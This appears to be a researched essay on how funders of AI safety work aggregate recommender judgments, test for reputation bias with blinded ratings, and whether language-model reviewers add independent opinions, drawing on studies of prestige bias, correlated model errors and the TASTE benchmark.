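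Funders of unusual research might accept some bad grants to avoid missing a good idea that most of the field dismisses. Averaging makes more sense when a bad grant could do serious harm, or when evaluators mostly make different errors. Neither rule protects against shared enthusiasm. A veto would, because the one sceptic in the first row could stop the grant, but it would also let any evaluator block an unpopular group. SFF's advisory panel lets sceptics raise concerns without giving them a veto. According to Manifund, SFF consulted the panel on 30 to 35 grants in 2026.

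SFF mixes the two rules by adding a Synthetic Mean Recommender to its individual recommenders. In 2026 this averaged recommender accounted for $10.40 million of the $63.13 million in the main round. SFF had also used one in 2024.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 figures, the averaged recommender behaved differently from individual recommenders. It gave money to only 31 of the 88 grants listed, and 42% of its $3.58 million went to three organisations: FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. SecureDNA received $1.5 million from individual recommenders and nothing from the average. SecureDNA may still have had value on the averaged curve, which is only one participant in the process and need not add money once other participants have filled a group's most valuable funding gap.

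Averaging may also favour well-known groups regardless of their quality. If only two of twelve recommenders look closely at an obscure group and the rest leave its curve at zero, its average will be low even if those two loved it. A famous group will probably get at least a moderate curve from everyone. A funder could reduce this advantage by averaging only the curves of recommenders who studied the application.

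### How to test for a reputation premium

A funder could directly measure part of the boost that reputation gives to ratings of AI safety work. It would collect research papers, policy briefs and other outputs from well-known groups, and randomly assign raters to see each one with or without its author's name. If the named copies scored higher on average, by more than chance would explain, the name must have caused the difference.

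A funder needs roughly 15.7/*d*² ratings made with names, and as many made without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between the two groups at the usual 5% significance level.

| True difference | Ratings per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 64 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |

Eight raters could provide 128 ratings by scoring 16 outputs each. Each rater would see half the outputs with names, and each output would be shown with names to half the raters, so strict raters and weak papers would affect the ratings with and without names equally. At an hour per rating, the test would take about a third of the time SFF asks of its recommenders in one round. Eight people are too few to represent the whole field, so it would be better to have more raters score fewer outputs each.

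A test of this size could easily miss a real premium. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, hiding names changed the scores of the random sample of White applicants by about 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small would take nearly 800 ratings. A premium is also harder to detect when raters in the blinded arm recognise the author. If 40% of them did, a true premium of 0.5 standard deviations would produce a measured difference of only about 0.3, and the funder would need 350 ratings instead of 128.

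Raters should guess who wrote each blinded output after they score it, as the NIH reviewers did. The funder shouldn't automatically discard ratings from people who guessed correctly, since they may know the subject best. It could make correct guesses less likely by using drafts that the groups haven't yet posted or presented.

A funder might also want to know whether showing names raises ratings for well-known groups and lowers them for unknown ones. It would have to include work from both and compare the effect of names on each, because a gain for one and a loss for the other could cancel out in the overall average. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two effects would take about 500 ratings, four times as many as the basic test. Several funders could share that work, since many already rely on the same raters.

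## Do AI reviewers add independent opinions?

A donor might hope that AI can supply the independent opinions that raters in a small field can't. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read every page of 200 applications, which is too many for twelve recommenders to read closely. It also has no friends in the field. Blinding should work better too, because the model gets only the text that the funder gives it, while a human rater may have heard about the project socially.

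### Names influence AI reviewers too

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini review ten papers from the journal *PNAS* under invented authors' names. They listed each author at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. The model keeps no memory of earlier requests, so they could submit the same paper thousands of times with different names, and they collected 402,500 responses.

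Papers from the little-known universities got quality scores about 1.0% lower when the model acted as an editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as a specialist reviewer. As a reviewer, it also recommended rejecting them 0.5 percentage points more often, compared with an average rejection rate of 6.7%. The difference in rejections only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

Having any name on the paper helped more. The model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often for papers with a named author than for anonymous ones, so even authors from little-known universities did better on average than anonymous authors. A funder that hid names on only some applications could therefore put those applications at a disadvantage.

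These effects are far smaller than the effect of Vernon Smith's name on human reviewers, but invented authors have no fame. The ten papers had also passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect the penalty to be at least as large for weaker papers.

They collected the responses between December 2024 and February 2025 from a model released in 2024. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested four models of a similar generation, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) reports that these four models rated 1,220 papers from 110 economics journals, and that their ratings broadly matched the journals' standing. Pataranutaporn's team also removed or replaced the authors' names on 330 papers. The models favoured elite universities, and prominent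 men over prominent women.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of five models that resisted the author descriptions in Zhao and colleagues' 2026 simulation, so not all newer models share the problem. But a model can have a bias that is hard to detect from its scores alone. Howell and colleagues cite an audit of nine models in which some biases barely showed in the scores but reappeared in the probabilities the models assigned to each possible score. For example, a model might give two papers a 7 but assign a higher probability to an 8 for the one from Stanford. Howell and colleagues also cite evidence that instructing a model to be fair is unreliable, and recommend removing the names instead.

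### Recognising a group without its name

Removing authors' names may not stop an AI reviewer from identifying them. When Howell and colleagues deleted the names from the ten papers in their study, GPT-4o-mini still correctly identified who had written six of them. It had no internet access, and the journal had published the papers after the model's training data ended, but preprints and press coverage had circulated earlier. The researchers had to change the titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising the papers.

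AI safety groups may be even easier to recognise, because much of the field posts its drafts, praise and criticism on public forums, which AI companies have very probably used as training data. A model could then link an anonymous proposal to a famous team, and its review could reflect what people have written about that team.

Direct evidence that AI reviewers recognise AI safety papers or the teams behind them is weak. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* reported that some models had memorised particular safety papers. A reader objected that one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in October 2025, two months before a paper it had supposedly memorised. A model might still know an earlier draft or guess the team from the topic.

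Even a model that never identifies the group could have learned the field's mistaken ideas about which research helps. In the earlier example, the average rating of twenty insiders had an error variance of 1.10. Adding an outsider with an error variance of 4, none of it shared with the insiders, reduced that by 0.09. Adding an AI reviewer with the same error variance, but including all the error that the insiders share, would reduce it by only 0.0025. Nobody seems to have measured which case better describes AI reviewers of AI safety work.

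### Why five models may count as little more than one

A donor who averages ratings from several companies' models may not be getting independent opinions, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

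Their third test is closer to grantmaking. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and the researchers rated a quarter of the pairings by hand. The models' errors, measured against the human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65 with each other. By the formula for the effective number of raters, five such models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that above about 1.5.

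Choosing models from different companies barely lowered the correlation. More accurate models had more similar errors, so a donor who picks the five most accurate models may get less variety than one who picks five at random. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, Kim and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.74. At that correlation, five models would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent opinions.

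The error correlation of 0.65 may be too high, because a mistake by the person who rated a résumé counts as an error for every model. If such mistakes made up 30% of the variance in the measured errors, the models' real error correlation would be 0.5, and five models would be worth 1.7 independent ones.

Answer keys do contain such mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on over 12,000 questions, 160 of which every model missed. All 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 did so on each of six others. The paper attributes this agreement to flaws in the test.

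More recent work still finds that models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, since a majority vote also counts weak and strong models equally. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but someone without the answer key couldn't have known which one to believe.

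AI errors can also get into ratings that appear to come from people. Howell and colleagues cite an estimate that AI may have substantially modified up to about 17% of the sentences in reviews at top computer science conferences. Suppose twelve raters and an AI model each make errors with a variance of 3, all unrelated to one another. If each rater averages her score with the model's, her error variance falls from 3 to 1.5. But the error variance of the panel's average rises from 0.25 to 0.81, because all twelve scores now contain the model's error.

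### How well do models judge AI safety proposals?

An independent opinion isn't much use if it is mostly noise. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experts prefer. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal.

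The researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This took about ten minutes per proposal, close to the nine minutes per application that the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks of its recommenders. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the two researchers in the other pair, which would happen about 50% of the time by guessing.

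| Researcher's confidence | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All ratings | 53% | 49% |

Human experts working alone agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Discussion didn't improve agreement between the pairs overall, as Hofer and colleagues also found with reviewers of medical care. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher was strongly confident after a discussion, and this was true of just 65 comparisons.

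The final test uses these confident ratings. It contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores matched it an estimated 77% of the time.

The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about 10 points either way. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would also have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5 may still have some skill, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning before answering.

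Every other model scored close enough to 50% that it could have been guessing. Fable 5 was also the only model that improved with extra reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question better, although raters were told not to focus on that. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

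In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to one another and the models hadn't. One of the test's creators replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader thought that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion, since Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

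A more basic problem is that nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. The ten researchers came from MATS and Constellation, a research centre, and may share mistaken ideas about which research reduces the risk. A model that scored 100% would reproduce all those mistakes, so a donor who already had the researchers' ratings would learn nothing from it. A model with better judgment would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with the researchers.

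Training an AI reviewer on a funder's old ratings could have the same drawback. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' ratings, the models often relied on simple rules, such as favoring techniques that a particular researcher liked.

But nothing suggests that today's models score badly on TASTE because their judgments are better than the ones they are scored against. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that models are too lenient. They approved about 65% of the machine learning proposals that experts considered unsound and 91% of those that experts considered sound. If half of all proposals are sound, a model's approval raises the chance that a proposal is sound only from 50% to 58%. With stricter instructions, the models rejected 85% of the unsound proposals, but a combined measure of accuracy on sound and unsound proposals rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so they probably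 rejected many more sound ones too.

One of *TASTE*'s creators expects models to get much better at judging research whose results can be scored, because tests of that skill are easier to build. The same person is unsure whether the skill would carry over to research that is hard to check, the kind funders of AI safety work mostly need to judge.

### A comparison with paid reviewers

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate whole papers, so its ratings are a useful comparison with TASTE's quick readings of short proposals. In October 2025, Reinstein and colleagues set out a plan to have OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro evaluate 59 social science papers that the experts had already rated. The model would score each paper on the same criteria, such as strength of evidence and relevance to global priorities, and write a review of it.

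The experts' evaluations of these papers are public, so GPT-5 Pro might match them because its training data included them. Reinstein and colleagues therefore planned a second phase with papers whose evaluations were not yet public. They also planned to compare how well the model and the experts predict which tier of journal will publish a paper. Those predictions can be checked against where the paper is published, though a journal's decision may also reflect the authors' prestige.

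If GPT-5 Pro agreed with an expert about as well as two experts agree with each other, The Unjournal might save money by using it. This level of agreement wouldn't show that the model adds an independent opinion, because it could have learned the same prejudices as the experts. Reinstein and colleagues could use the journal predictions to help test this, by checking whether the model and the experts tend to be wrong about the same papers.

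### What funders could use AI reviewers for

One well-supported use is to test whether applicants' names affect the AI reviewer's own scores. A funder could submit the same application many times, sometimes under a famous founder's name and sometimes under an invented one, and compare the scores. If they differ, the funder should at least remove names before using that model. If they don't, the model may still have recognised the group from the rest of the application, so the funder should also ask it to guess who applied. The test can't show whether human raters would change their scores.

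AI could also help human raters avoid simple mistakes. In TASTE's recorded discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because a researcher had misread the proposal and another 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A model could point out the passage or paper that a rater had missed, and the rater could check it herself. The funder should give raters these corrections without the model's own score, so that it doesn't influence all their scores.

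A funder that wants AI ratings could average several models' ratings and treat the result as roughly one opinion. It should show the donor that result separately from the human average. If five AI scores were averaged equally with twelve human ones, the AI scores would carry 29% of the weight but contribute perhaps one and a half independent opinions.
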